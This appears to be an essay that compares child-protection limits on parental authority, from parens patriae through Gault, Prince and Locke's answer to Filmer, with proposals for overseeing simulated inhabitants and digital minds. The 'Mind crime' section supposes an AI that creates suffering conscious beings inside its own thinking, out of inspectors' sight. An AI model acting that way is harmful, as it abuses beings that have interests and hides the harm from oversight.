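# Child-protection limits on parental autonomy as a model for overseeing simulated inhabitants

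## What is being compared, and who proposed it?

Parents can usually choose a child's food, school, religion and bedtime without asking anyone's permission, a freedom lawyers call parental autonomy. Child protection, a part of public law and social work, limits that freedom. It allows a state to investigate a family when there is evidence that the parents are harming the child and, in serious cases, to remove the child.

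A simulated world exists only as a running computation, like the town in a video game. Suppose a future world of this kind had inhabitants who could feel and want things, and whose lives could go well or badly for them. Whoever ran it would hold more power over them than any parent holds over a child, because the weather, the walls and the inhabitants' own memories would all be data on that person's machine. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a long list of tentative theses, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggest that society may need something like child protective services for minds in this position.

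### The three parties

The comparison has the same three places on each side.

| Place | In a family | In a simulated world |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the power | Parent | World-builder: the person or body that makes or owns the world and controls its settings and its inhabitants |
| Lives under it | Child | Simulated inhabitant: a being that lives wholly inside the computed world and has interests that others can damage |
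| May step in | The state, through its agencies and courts | Outside authority: a state or other body, independent of the world-builder, with power to inspect the world or intervene in it |

Child protection exists because children have interests they cannot enforce themselves, so somebody else must be able to enforce them. Lawyers trace the state's role here to *parens patriae*, the doctrine that the state is the guardian of last resort for those who cannot protect themselves. Ownership and contracts between adults don't need this third party, because nobody has to speak for a thing and each adult can complain or walk away. Simulated inhabitants seem to be in a position similar to children's, but more extreme.

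The comparison assumes that simulated inhabitants, like children, have interests. Philosophers call the relevant property moral status. Bostrom and Shulman adopt a definition on which an entity has moral status if and only if it, or its interests, matter morally to some degree for the entity's own sake. Many things are bad for a child, but nothing is bad for a cathedral, which matters because people love it and use it.

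It is a large assumption that simulated inhabitants could be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman support it with the thesis of substrate independence, which holds that conscious experience depends on a system having the right computational structure, whether that structure runs on neurons or silicon chips. They think a faithful enough emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and that some AI systems with very different designs could be too, though they find it unclear whether any present system is. They name John Searle and Ned Block among the philosophers whose views they reject. A reader who agrees with Searle will see no question of oversight, because the simulated world would contain nobody to protect.

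Bostrom and Shulman also hold that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Equal status does not mean identical treatment, though. They point out that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm their child: the child's own status and the special tie between them. A social worker who has never met the child has only the first of these reasons, as would an outside authority looking into somebody else's simulated world.

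### What Bostrom and Shulman propose

Bostrom and Shulman first drafted their propositions in 2020. The 2023 version, listed as forthcoming in the *Cambridge Journal of Law, Politics, and Art*, opens with a warning that they are not ready to endorse the propositions with confidence. The proposition on child protection is one sentence long. They write that "some analog of the protective services that guard against human child abuse" may be needed, because somebody could create digital minds and imprison them, mistreat them severely, copy them against their will, manipulate them or murder them, all inside a computer and out of sight.

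The comparison is part of a broader claim by Bostrom and Shulman that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing such minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers. Child-protection agencies don't monitor homes this way. They depend heavily on someone outside the family, such as a teacher, doctor or neighbour, to notice a problem, and then they investigate. A mind in a private computer has no such outsider to notice its treatment. That is a reason to want a protective service, but it also means that a service modelled on child protection might never hear of a case.

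To address privacy concerns, Bostrom and Shulman propose an inspector that is itself a digital mind. It would have full access to the private machine, report whether there was criminal activity, and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public, so both the owner and the authority could verify how it worked. They also concede that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

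Regulators would also act earlier than child-protection agencies, which do not vet couples before they conceive. Firms and states that create minds for profit or policy may lack the instincts and sympathies that normally restrain parents, and Bostrom and Shulman conclude that regulators must prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be adequately good. The paper thus recommends control over creation, routine inspection of hardware, and the rescue of mistreated minds. Only the rescue closely resembles what happens to families, and someone could accept that power while rejecting the other two.

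They also do not treat every harm as abuse. They suggest that some limited harms to computer characters might be justified where people could permissibly treat a human or an animal the same way in similar circumstances. The exceptions may be narrower for digital minds, they add, since it may be easier to build minds that reach important goals without suffering. They rule out creating suffering minds for entertainment.

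*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"*, posted on LessWrong, calls some of the paper's points "too conservative, too anthropomorphic", as if Bostrom and Shulman were stretching the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights over circumstances it does not fit. The objection applies with some force to the child-protection idea, which borrows a human institution designed for small, dependent, biological children. A reply written as if by Bostrom and Shulman describes the propositions as the working outline of a book project they had abandoned, so the paper's one sentence on child protection is limited support for the idea. It names an institution and gives a reason for wanting it, but any argument that the institution would work has to come from looking at child protection itself.

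### Mind crime

Bostrom and Shulman also consider a case in which the world-builder is an AI, rather than a person or company, and the world is inside its own thinking. They use the term "mind crime" for an AI creating conscious or otherwise morally significant beings within its own mind and abusing them, citing Bostrom's 2014 work.

Bostrom and Shulman use acting as an illustration. A contented digital actor may play a character who is in pain or bereaved without harming anyone, just as human actors do. But if the actor uses a kind of method acting that produces an inner model of the character so complete that the model really grieves, then the model is a victim, even though the actor feels fine and the audience has seen only a performance. An inspector searching the machine for a simulated village would miss this victim, because finding it would require reading the actor's thoughts. Bostrom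 and Shulman accept that protective rules may have to cover what an AI does only in its own mind.

The family comparison is weakest here, because social workers don't police what parents imagine. Policing what an AI imagines could be justified only by the hypothesis that the imagined person is more than imagined, and an authority would need some way to tell a suffering person from a vivid thought about one. Child-protection practice doesn't help with that, because social workers never have to establish that a child can suffer.

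### Simulants, and how many there might be

The beings most plainly at issue are what Shiller (2026) calls "simulants" in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Simulants, one of the report's categories, are digital minds that live mainly inside simulated environments and pursue their own goals there, forming relationships and even societies. People might make them for entertainment, art or research, and watch them as they watch reality television. Shiller adds that some makers might be malevolent, or simply want to "play god". He describes the characters of *The Sims* and *Dwarf Fortress* as primitive forerunners and regards digital minds in general as still largely hypothetical.

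Shiller counts minds by what an observer can see and leaves open whether they are conscious. A high score therefore means that a system would look like somebody, which is a weaker claim than the assumption that it is somebody. He scores each kind of system from 1 to 3 on five traits: consistent goals, a stable personality, the ability to navigate an environment, the capacity to learn and grow, and general intelligence. He then squares the total and divides by 225, the highest possible result. Simulants score 3 on everything except navigation, where they score 2, so their total is 14 and their final score is 196/225, or about 0.87. Virtual friends also score 0.87, and virtual employees score 0.36.

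His projections for simulants come from a simulation that repeatedly samples from guessed ranges for inputs such as the date of the first viable product, market size and adoption speed.

| Year | Median | Mean | 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0 | 57 million | 452 million |
| 2035 | 0 | 940 million | 8.5 billion |
| 2040 | 0 | 1.9 billion | 19 billion |
| 2045 | 0 | 2.6 billion | 24 billion |
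| 2050 | 0 | 3.6 billion | 31 billion |

A median of zero means that at least half of the runs have no simulants, even in 2050. The mean is large because a minority of runs produce enormous populations. Simulants make up roughly 30 per cent of the mean total for all digital minds in 2050 (12.1 billion) and contribute nothing to the median total (1.34 billion). Shiller says they serve no obvious need and might be controversial, yet could turn out to be the largest group. He also warns that the inputs reflect his own biases. His headline estimate for all digital minds by 2050 is hundreds of millions in the abstract, submitted in December 2025, but could be billions in the report's summary. The table suggests that there will probably be no simulants but possibly billions, and it is hard to plan an institution that would have to cope with either.

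Shiller's hardware figures bear more directly on the fear of hidden worlds. He considers several estimates of how much computing one mind needs. If a mind needs what a whole human brain may need, about 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, then one Nvidia H100, a recent data-centre chip, could run two at its peak speed. If a mind needs only as much as a small language model, Llama-2 7B, the same chip could run around 1,400. These numbers come from dividing the chip's peak speed by his estimates, and they ignore memory and every other practical limit. But on the lower estimate, a world-builder would not need a data centre to simulate a village.

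In the report's entry on simulants, Shiller assumes that they run continuously, day and night, but elsewhere he expects the most numerous digital minds, simulants included, to lack "robust, continuous lives". The difference affects the comparison with children, because a child-protection agency can visit the same child in March and again in June. If most inhabitants exist for only an afternoon, an authority modelled on child protection would nearly always arrive too late.

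### The legal starting point, and what a model would have to supply

Simulated inhabitants have no protected rights today. In law they would be part of a program, which is property, as is the machine that runs it. The owner may edit, pause, sell or delete the program, subject to the rules on copyright, contract and computer misuse that cover any other software. Bostrom and Shulman observe that software piracy involving digital minds could amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Property rules would treat the owner as the victim of that theft, and would recognise no victim if the owner mistreated the inhabitants.

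If an employee reported that a game studio was keeping a simulated village in permanent terror because subscribers pay to watch, an authority would first need a ground for acting, since the studio wrote all of the village's code and owns the computers. Moral status gives the villagers a claim to decent treatment, but it does not settle who may enforce that claim against the studio. The authority would then need a threshold for how bad the harm must be and how strong the evidence, because permanent terror is an easy case but a village with ordinary illnesses and funerals is not.

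The authority would also need a way to find out whether the employee's report is true. The employee may be mistaken or have a grudge, and the villagers' own word may be worth little if the studio built contentment into them. Bostrom and Shulman's inspector would partly solve this problem. The authority must also have a duty to act, or it could agree with the report and do nothing. Child-protection systems have had to take a position on each of these points, and their record of mistakes helps in judging those positions.

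The last requirement is a remedy. A social worker who removes a child can take the child to a grandmother or a foster home. The villagers can live only in a running simulation, so the authority would have to keep the studio's world running under new control or build another for them to move to. Switching off the machine might kill the people the authority meant to help.

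## By what right does a state overrule a parent?

The game studio owns its code and its computers, so an authority that wants to intervene in the terrified village needs a stronger reason than disapproval. A social worker who wants to intervene in a family needs one too. Parents don't own their children, but the law leaves them in charge, and a stranger who thinks they are doing it badly has no right to take over. The state has claimed that right for centuries under *parens patriae*, Latin for "parent of the country".

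### From the king's wards to the House of Refuge

Blackstone, the eighteenth-century writer on English law, called the king the general guardian of all infants (which then meant anyone under age), "idiots, and lunatics". *A Reexamination of the Parens Patriae Power* (Hong, 2021) gives the usual history. English kings exercised this guardianship through the Court of Chancery, which claimed jurisdiction over children who needed protection. After independence, the American states claimed the king's power as their own.

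Barry Feld, a historian of the juvenile court whom Hong cites, traces the doctrine to medieval rules for securing property and feudal succession, not to the protection of battered children, so the Crown had its own interest in the children it guarded. Chancery later used the power against living fathers. *Brief of Legal History and Family Law Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), submitted to the U.S. Supreme Court by Cai, Ziegler and colleagues, cites *Wellesley v. Wellesley* (1828), in which the House of Lords upheld the Chancellor's refusal to return children to a father he had judged unfit.

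Scholars disagree about how much of this history is accurate. Ferrer (2023), in *Razing & Rebuilding Delinquency Courts*, puts the origin in the thirteenth century. One historian Hong cites finds the doctrine firmly established in the courts only in the late eighteenth century. Another, Douglas Rendleman, rejects the descent from Chancery. On his account, Americans took from the English poor laws the practice of removing poor children, and judges added the Latin name afterwards. If he is right, the American power began as a way of managing the poor. The New York House of Refuge, incorporated in 1824, fits his account. A Maine State Legislature paper that draws on Rendleman describes it as a modified poor law, whose founders wanted to take paupers' children out of dirty and idle homes.

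Philadelphia had its own House of Refuge by 1826, and the leading American case arose there. Mary Ann Crouse's mother told a justice of the peace that she could not control her daughter's "vicious conduct", and he committed the girl to the House. Her father petitioned for *habeas corpus*, which asks a court to decide whether a detention is lawful. According to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, he argued that the state had locked up his daughter without a jury trial. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania rejected the petition in *Ex parte Crouse* (1839), in an opinion of about a page.

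The judges reasoned that the House was "not a prison, but a school", because it aimed to reform children, not punish them, and that confinement there was no worse than in any school. They held that the common guardian of the community could replace incompetent or corrupt parents, because the public had a paramount interest in the virtue and knowledge of its members. Education strictly belonged to the public, and parents usually had charge of it only because it could seldom be in better hands. Their right of control was "a natural, but not an unalienable one". The judges concluded that releasing the girl would be extremely cruel, but they did not mention anything she had done.

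On this reasoning, parents are something like licensees, who hold their power as long as the public is satisfied with them. A court that took the same view of world-builders could treat the studio's control of the village as a permission that the state may withdraw. But the argument depends on the claim that children are members of the public, and the villagers are not.

### The juvenile courts and Gerald Gault

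Other courts followed the decision. The Maryland Court of Appeals printed the *Crouse* opinion after its own when it upheld the state's House of Refuge laws in 1869. Illinois opened the first juvenile court in 1899, and Hong reports that all but three states had one by 1920 and every jurisdiction by 1945. The encyclopedia entry *Juvenile Justice* traces several features of these courts to the refuge laws, including commitment for an indefinite period and a single authority over young offenders, neglected children and children who were merely unmanageable. The judge was supposed to act as a wise parent would, and on that reasoning the child did not need a lawyer.

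In June 1964, officers in Gila County, Arizona, detained fifteen-year-old Gerald Gault over a lewd telephone call. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Gault* (1967) describes what followed. By one account of the first hearing, Gerald said he only dialled the number and handed the telephone to a friend. The probation officer remembered him admitting the lewd remarks, and the judge remembered him admitting one of them. The judge said he would think about it and sent Gerald back to the Detention Home. After three or four days, the officers drove him home. The record does not explain why they had kept him or why they let him go. His mother then received a note on plain paper giving the time of a further hearing on his "delinquency". The juvenile court committed him to the State Industrial School.

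Gault's parents petitioned for his release, lost in the Arizona courts, and won in the US Supreme Court. Justice Fortas, writing for the Court, took the view that Mary Ann's father had wanted the court to take in *Crouse*. He wrote that an industrial school or a "receiving home" is, "however euphemistic the title", a place of confinement, where guards and a fixed routine replace a child's family, possibly for years. The encyclopedia entry *Gault, In Re* lists the rights the Court granted to children in such proceedings: written notice of the specific charges, notice of the right to a lawyer (whom the state must supply if the family cannot pay), the chance to confront and cross-examine witnesses, and notice of the right against self-incrimination. It adds that the Court thought "unbridled discretion" a poor substitute for principle and procedure.

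The Court rejected the argument that good intentions make safeguards unnecessary, though it did not say that the state must never act as a child's guardian. The Pennsylvania judges had argued that a kind purpose made a jury unnecessary, but Fortas saw that a well-meaning official can still believe the wrong witness.

### What American parents have won

While states were setting up juvenile courts, the Supreme Court gave parents constitutional grounds for resisting other kinds of state control. In *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), it reversed the conviction of a teacher who had taught a child to read German, because the state could not stop parents from seeking such lessons or teachers from giving them. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, it struck down an Oregon law that would have required nearly all children to attend public schools. Parents could choose a private or religious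 school because the child "is not the mere creature of the state" (quoted in Education Next, *Parents Win Key Supreme Court Test in Mahmoud v. Taylor*).

In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents refused to send their children to school after the eighth grade. The Supreme Court held that compulsory high school would press the children to conform to a world hostile to Amish beliefs, and that the state could not require them to attend. In *Troxel v. Granville* (2000), the Court sided with a mother after a Washington court ordered more visits between her children and their grandparents than she wanted. The leading opinion called parents' interest in the care and control of their children "perhaps the oldest of the fundamental liberty interests" the Court had recognised.

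The recent cases are about schools and sexuality. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, objected on religious grounds to five storybooks with gay and transgender themes. The school board had let them withdraw their children from those lessons, then ended the option. Six justices held that the parents were entitled to advance notice and an opt-out while the case continued. They applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which requires a government to show that its policy is narrowly tailored to an interest of the highest order. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, objected that the majority had created a "parental veto power" over the curriculum, in a passage quoted by National Review.

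The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026) went further. California allowed schools to tell parents about a child's gender transition at school only if the child agreed. On 2 March 2026 the Court restored an order in favour of the parents while the state's appeal continued. Colorado Politics' *Supreme Court punts on school secret gender transition cases* (2026) counts the vote as 6–3. The unsigned opinion relied on religious freedom and also on the general parental right in *Meyer* and *Pierce*. The Court read that right, together with *Parham v. J.R.*, a 1979 decision on mental health care, as including a share in decisions about a child's mental health. Justice Barrett stressed in a concurrence that the ruling was preliminary, and Justice Kagan's dissent was largely about the Court's haste. Even Kagan, in a line Barrett quotes, had no doubt that parents have rights concerning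 their children.

The law remains unsettled. In April the Supreme Court declined two similar cases, one from Florida and one from Massachusetts. CBS News' *Supreme Court turns away parental rights dispute involving child's gender transition* (2026) describes the Massachusetts case. The Court has since agreed to hear *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson*, about Washington's rules on runaway children in shelters. Truthout's *This Supreme Court Case Could Open the Floodgates to Anti-Trans Lawsuits*, an opinion piece by a law professor, gives 7 December 2026 as the date for argument. The only question is whether the parents have standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to let them sue.

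These parents fought over languages, schools, beliefs, visits and information, and none claimed a right to hurt a child. *Mirabelli* explicitly states that California may still enforce its child-abuse laws and remove children from unfit parents. Cai and colleagues similarly sum up the historical record, calling parental rights "fundamental but far from absolute". A world-builder who adopted all of this case law would therefore gain considerable freedom over what the inhabitants learn and worship, but no defence for keeping them in terror.

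### Prince v. Massachusetts

*Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), a small U.S. Supreme Court case about magazines, best shows how the two lines of authority meet. Sarah Prince was a Jehovah's Witness in Brockton with two young sons and legal custody of her nine-year-old niece, Betty Simmons. Every week she went out to offer the magazines *Watchtower* and *Consolation* on the street. A school attendance officer named Perkins had already warned her about taking the children along. On the evening of 18 December 1941 she meant to go without them, but they cried and she gave in.

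Prince and Betty stood about twenty feet apart near a street corner. Betty held up the magazines, and her canvas bag advertised them at five cents a copy. Nobody took one from her that night. Shortly before a quarter to nine, Perkins arrived and asked for the girl's name. Prince refused to give it, and he gave them five minutes to get off the street. Prince told him that Betty was exercising her God-given and constitutional right to preach the gospel, then took her home to bed.

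Massachusetts banned boys under twelve and girls under eighteen from selling newspapers, magazines or any other goods in a street or public place. Anyone who gave a child goods knowing the child meant to sell them unlawfully faced a fine of ten to two hundred dollars or up to two months in jail. A parent or guardian who let a child work unlawfully faced, for a first offence, a fine of two to ten dollars or up to five days in jail. The state courts convicted Prince of both offences and imposed moderate fines, but overturned a third conviction, for refusing to identify Betty. The trial courts also excluded testimony that Betty believed preaching was her duty and that neglecting it would bring her "everlasting destruction at Armageddon".

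Prince conceded that the state could restrict freedom of the press for children, and argued instead from religious freedom, hers and Betty's, and from the parental right in *Meyer*. Justice Rutledge, for the majority, accepted that there is a private realm of family life which the state cannot enter, and that a law like this one would be invalid if it applied to adults. He nevertheless upheld the convictions.

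Rutledge started from powers that nobody in the case disputed. States already required school attendance, regulated child labour and compelled vaccination, and parents could not avoid these rules on religious grounds. He concluded that the state has wider authority over children's activities than over adults', especially at work and in public places. Prince argued that Massachusetts still had to show a clear and present danger to Betty, who had stood near her guardian doing no more than other children did on the same pavement. Rutledge answered that a guardian's presence reduces the dangers of the street without removing them. Street preaching can lead to ugly scenes, and although adults may choose to face them, the legislature could protect children with a flat rule. "Parents may be free to become martyrs themselves", he wrote, but they may not make martyrs of their children before the children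 are old enough to choose. He confined the ruling to public preaching on streets and in similar places.

Many summaries report the vote as 5–4. MTSU's *Prince v. Massachusetts*, an online encyclopedia article, says that Rutledge wrote for all but two members of the Court. The opinions themselves divide differently:

| Justices | The convictions | Rutledge's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rutledge, Stone, Black, Reed, Douglas | Uphold | Accept |
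| Jackson, Roberts, Frankfurter | Uphold | Reject: the line should depend on the kind of activity, not on age |
| Murphy | Reverse | Reject: the state must prove a grave and immediate danger |

Eight justices thus voted against Prince, and only Murphy would have cleared her. The 5–4 figure is correct only as a count of who accepted the majority's reasons.

Murphy argued that a state that restricts religious practice must prove the restriction is necessary. The evils it sought to prevent had to be "grave, immediate, substantial", and in his view Massachusetts had produced no evidence of any, since Betty was orderly and supervised and wanted to be there. He added that Jehovah's Witnesses had suffered beatings and harassment under little-used laws, and that courts should hesitate to approve another law that officials could use against them.

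Jackson objected to the Court's decision a year earlier in *Murdock v. Pennsylvania*, which had given selling religious literature on the street the same status as worship in church. If the two were equal, Jackson wrote, a state that could apply child labour law to street selling could also apply it to worship, and officials could interfere with any child's religious upbringing in the name of health or welfare. He preferred to leave activities that concern only members of a faith almost completely free and to let the state regulate believers when they go out to raise money from the public.

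Jackson's line would appeal to a world-builder, because a sealed simulation is about as far from the public street as possible, but it would not protect the builder if the inhabitants have moral status. Jackson wrote that limits begin when an activity collides with the liberties of others. Inhabitants with moral status count as others, so the builder is never acting in private. Jackson did not explain what protects children from a faith they were born into and have not joined in the way adults do. Rutledge did, and an outside authority would do better to follow him.

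In *Prince*, Rutledge upheld a general rule that a legislature had made in advance, without evidence that Betty had come to harm. By analogy, a legislature might forbid studios from selling tickets to their inhabitants' funerals without proving that any one inhabitant minded. But the penalty in *Prince* was a fine, and Betty stayed with her aunt. The decision does not support seizing a world because of a general worry about what builders do.

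### The child's interest and the public's

Rutledge based the state's power on an interest "of youth itself, and of the whole community" in protecting children from abuse and giving them the chance to grow into "free and independent well-developed men and citizens". Over the next few pages he described the state first as *parens patriae* and then as using its police power, the general power to regulate for the public good. Hong distinguishes the two by their main beneficiary. A state acts as *parens patriae* when it cares for a particular person, and uses its police power when it protects everybody else. In her example, a state may commit mentally ill adults either because they cannot look after themselves or because they are dangerous.

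With ordinary children, the two grounds usually support the same action. Vaccination protects both the child and the neighbours. School helps the child and gives the country voters and workers, so courts need not decide how much of a truancy law rests on each ground. In unusual cases, only one ground may apply. Suppose doctors expect a six-year-old girl to die before she is ten, and her father beats her. She will not live to be an adult citizen and she is no danger to anybody, yet no child-protection agency would regard this as a reason to leave her with him. Her own interest in not being beaten is enough to justify protecting her. Similarly, the state may look after the mentally ill adult in Hong's example even if there is no prospect that he will vote or work.

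Simulated inhabitants resemble the girl in this respect. As long as they live wholly inside their world, they will never vote, work, pay taxes or commit a crime outside it. The public interest that the *Crouse* judges called paramount was an interest in the community's own members, so it does not cover the inhabitants. Their own interests still count, because those do not depend on membership.

One defence of the public ground is that cruelty to simulated beings makes the builder cruel to other people. That would be a legitimate concern if true, but it justifies the wrong rule. It would apply equally to a player who tortures a character with no inner life, and it would give the authority no reason to act against a builder who abuses the inhabitants but treats his neighbours well. A better defence is that the inhabitants may form a society of their own, which has an interest in how its young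 grow up. That interest is real, but it belongs to the inhabitants, so an authority that acted on it would still be acting for them.

An authority that can appeal only to the inhabitants' interests has less power over them than a state has over families. It could stop the terror, but it could not justifiably require villagers to learn the language of the country where the server is located or to grow up loyal to that country's constitution. Whether it could insist on schooling at all is less clear. People have their own interest in learning and in having choices, regardless of citizenship, and a builder who kept every villager ignorant would be wronging them. But officials would be judging what counts as a good upbringing in a society they have never lived in. The nearest precedent is *Yoder*, since the Amish also raise children for a life apart, and there the Court held that Wisconsin could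 not require Amish children to attend the last years of schooling. Justice Douglas, dissenting in part, thought the children should have been asked for their views, and asking the villagers would be a sensible first step.

The remaining ground also needs adjusting, because many inhabitants may be adults. According to Hong, the state's power to intervene rests on a deficiency in the parents, the immaturity of the child, or both. An intelligent forty-year-old villager is not immature. She needs help because she cannot leave, sue or call the police, which is due to the builder's power over her rather than any defect in her mind. An authority could therefore restrain the builder on her behalf without gaining any right to run her life, whereas a court that takes a child from its parents has to put another adult in charge.

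Nineteenth-century cities paid for houses of refuge partly because respectable people were afraid of poor children on the streets. People outside a simulation have no such reason to fear the orphans inside it, so protecting the public can't justify oversight there. The remaining justification, the welfare of the inhabitants themselves, is morally better but gives taxpayers less reason to fund inspectors.

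### A protector with too much power

Ferrer thinks the whole doctrine of *parens patriae* should be abandoned. He criticizes the American delinquency court and leaves the courts that deal with abused and neglected children to other critics, but his objection is to the doctrine itself. He argues that it lets a state disclaim a parent's duty to care for a child until it chooses to claim a parent's right to control one, and that officials then use that control for the state's purposes. In his account, the juvenile court was a tool for assimilating the children of immigrants and the poor, though its founders described this as rescue and perhaps sincerely saw it that way. He accepts that poor implementation and a lack of money contributed to the court's failure, but he mainly blames the doctrine, because he thinks the system works as its founders designed it.

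The early history supports him. The Pennsylvania judges allowed a girl's indefinite confinement on the theory that she had no grounds for complaint. According to a government abstract in the NCJRS library, nineteenth-century judges committed minors to reformatories under *parens patriae* for acts that were not crimes. Applying the doctrine to simulated worlds could make the problem worse. Hong's second principle is that a state that intervenes takes the position of a "super-parent". An authority that took over the village on that principle would inherit the studio's controls, including the power to rewrite the villagers, who would still be under an absolute ruler.

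Ferrer complains that officials put the state's interest in manufacturing useful citizens above the child's interest. This part of his objection is weaker without the public ground, because an authority for simulated inhabitants would have no such citizens to manufacture. But its officials could put other interests above the inhabitants' own. They might want to study the villagers, or to keep the world running because their agency's budget depends on it, and they would probably describe either as care.

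Hong accepts much of the same history but would keep the doctrine, using research on child development to check whether a state that claims to act for children really does. This test is reasonable for children because psychologists know a great deal about them. It isn't yet available for simulated inhabitants, since nobody has studied how they fare under good conditions.

The other reply, from *Gault*, is that rights and hearings can restrain a well-meaning guardian. Here, that would require the authority to tell the builder exactly what it alleges, prove it before an independent judge, let the builder question its witnesses, and give the inhabitants a lawyer who works for neither side. That lawyer matters most, because the other lawyers will be defending the builder's property and the authority. The authority's power is justified by the inhabitants' interests, so a judge could also limit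 it to acts that serve them, which would rule out editing them for convenience.

Procedure restrains the state imperfectly, even when it is children who need protecting. Rosenberg (1984) describes the Supreme Court as returning to *parens patriae* in *Schall v Martin*, a case about detaining juveniles before trial, only seventeen years after *Gault*. Hearings also protect people only if someone asks for them. Mary Ann Crouse's case reached the judges because her father petitioned, and Gerald Gault's because his parents did. Once an authority had taken over a simulated village, the only outsider with a similar motive to petition would be the studio that had terrorised it. The studio should keep the right to challenge the authority in court, since it would have a strong motive to look for the authority's mistakes. The law would also have to give the villagers' lawyer standing to sue the authority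 in their name.

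## Does making a being give authority over it?

A studio taken to court for terrorising its simulated villagers would probably appeal first to its property rights. If the judge replied that people with moral status are nobody's property, the studio could argue instead that it made the villagers, that they would not exist without it, and that a maker may do as it likes with what it has made. Few parents would openly say this about their children today, but it was a serious position in seventeenth-century England. John Locke's famous answer to it does not cover someone who builds a simulated world.

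### Filmer's fathers

In *Patriarcha*, written around 1640 and published in 1680, the English royalist Sir Robert Filmer argued that kings get their power from fatherhood, not from the people. He claimed that God made Adam lord of his children, that the patriarchs after Adam had the same royal authority over theirs, and that every king is, or is regarded as, the heir of those first fathers. Filmer wrote that a father "governs by no other law than by his own will", and that no nation gives children a legal remedy against a father who governs them unjustly.

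Robert Filmer held that the law of nature binds every father to do his best to preserve his family, but that his children can't enforce this duty. A well-meaning world-builder could likewise sincerely accept that he owes his inhabitants good government and still deny that anyone outside may check whether they get it.

Filmer also let a father's power pass to people who had fathered nobody. He wrote that a child who inherits a throne has a father's right over a "grey-headed multitude". By the same reasoning, a company that bought the village would acquire all the studio's power over villagers it had no part in making, which is an odd result for a theory that bases authority on making.

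To argue that begetting a child gives power over it, Filmer relied mostly on Scripture, but also on a remark by the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius that parents acquire rights over their children by generation. Franklin-Hall's *Creation and Authority* (2012), a study of Locke's views on parents, shows how selectively Filmer read Grotius. Grotius thought parents had the right to direct a young child in everything, an older child at home only in what concerns the household, and a grown child who has left home in nothing. Filmer kept the remark about generation and called these limits a mistake. Thomas Hobbes complained in 1642 that writers treated it as self-evident that "what I have generated is mine". He held instead that a child consents to obey whoever could otherwise destroy it.

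### Locke's answer

Locke thought Filmer had asserted his main premise without arguing for it. In *Of Adam's Title to Sovereignty by Fatherhood*, a chapter of the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1690), Locke therefore supplied the best argument he had heard from others, that fathers have power over their children's lives because they give them life and being.

Locke's first reply is that someone who gives a thing does not always have the right to take it back. His second is that parents do not give life, because giving life to something that does not yet exist means making its parts, fitting them together and putting a living soul into them. A ploughman who fathers a child can do none of this, and even anatomists who spend their lives dissecting bodies admit that they don't know what many of the parts are for. Locke challenges any father who thinks himself an artist at this work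 to list the parts he made, say when the soul arrived and how the "engine" thinks, and mend it when it breaks.

Making something so intricate also requires a design, and Locke doubted that one father in a thousand thinks of anything beyond his present appetite. Even couples who want a child, he argued, contribute little more than Deucalion and his wife, who in the Greek fable made people by throwing pebbles over their heads. He concluded that only God, who intends the work and knows how it is done, is the maker of human beings and has a maker's authority over them.

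Locke also argued that even if parents did make their children, and this gave them absolute power, the mother would have at least an equal share of it, since the child grows inside her from her own substance. A ruler who shares his subjects with someone who has the same title is not an absolute ruler. This argument applies rather well to a studio, where dozens of designers and programmers would have made the villagers. If making confers the title, each of them has a share. The company's shareholders, who wrote no code, would have to claim it through employment contracts.

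Locke made a concession that causes a problem here. He wrote that anyone who really could frame a living creature and put a soul into it "might indeed have some pretence to destroy his own workmanship", where "pretence" means a claim. This did not weaken his argument in 1690, because only God met the description.

### Nozick's trees and Okin's mothers

Locke also held that people own what they make by their own labour out of materials that nobody else has a claim to, which seems to imply that a mother owns her child. The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), thought Locke had to answer Filmer in such detail because he needed to show that his own theory of property didn't lead to Filmer's conclusion.

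Nozick read Locke's passage about the ploughman as an attempt to explain why parents do not own their children. On this reading, people own only what they make by a process they fully understand. Franklin-Hall sets out Nozick's objection that people who plant seeds on their land and water them own the trees, even though they do not know how a tree grows. If the rule were right, hardly anybody would own anything. Nozick also rejected two other explanations. Locke cannot say that human beings are a kind of thing nobody can own, because he says God owns them. He also cannot say that God's ownership rules out human ownership, because God made the trees too, and people own those.

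If Nozick is right, a maker needs to know very little about how a thing works to have a claim over it. Someone who trained an inhabitant's mind by trial and error, without understanding it, would have as good a claim as someone who wrote every line of its code.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin, in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), used the same premises to refute Nozick. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

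1. Every person owns herself, and therefore her labour.
2. A person who makes something by her labour, out of materials that are hers or that nobody else claims, owns what she makes.
3. A mother makes a child by her labour, out of her own body and "a minute quantity of abundantly available and otherwise useless resources".
4. So the mother owns the child.
5. Everybody has a mother, so everybody starts life as another person's property and nobody owns herself, which contradicts the first step.

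Libertarians usually try to avoid Okin's conclusion that mothers own their children by denying that mothers really make children, or by exempting persons from the rule that labour gives ownership. Hicks (2015), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, thinks neither reply works, because a libertarian can escape the conclusion only by requiring an involuntary transfer of property, which many libertarians find just as unacceptable as owning people. Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, gives a more cautious version of the conclusion, in which the mother owns her offspring at least until it has developed certain properties and capabilities. This version is more dangerous for simulated inhabitants than it looks, because a world-builder, unlike a mother, could stop every inhabitant from developing whichever capability would end his ownership.

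A world-builder can't deny that he made his inhabitants. But if making something gives ownership of it, with no exception for persons, then his mother owns him, his labour and the village he built with it. He therefore needs the exception himself, and if the villagers are persons too, he can't explain why it leaves them out.

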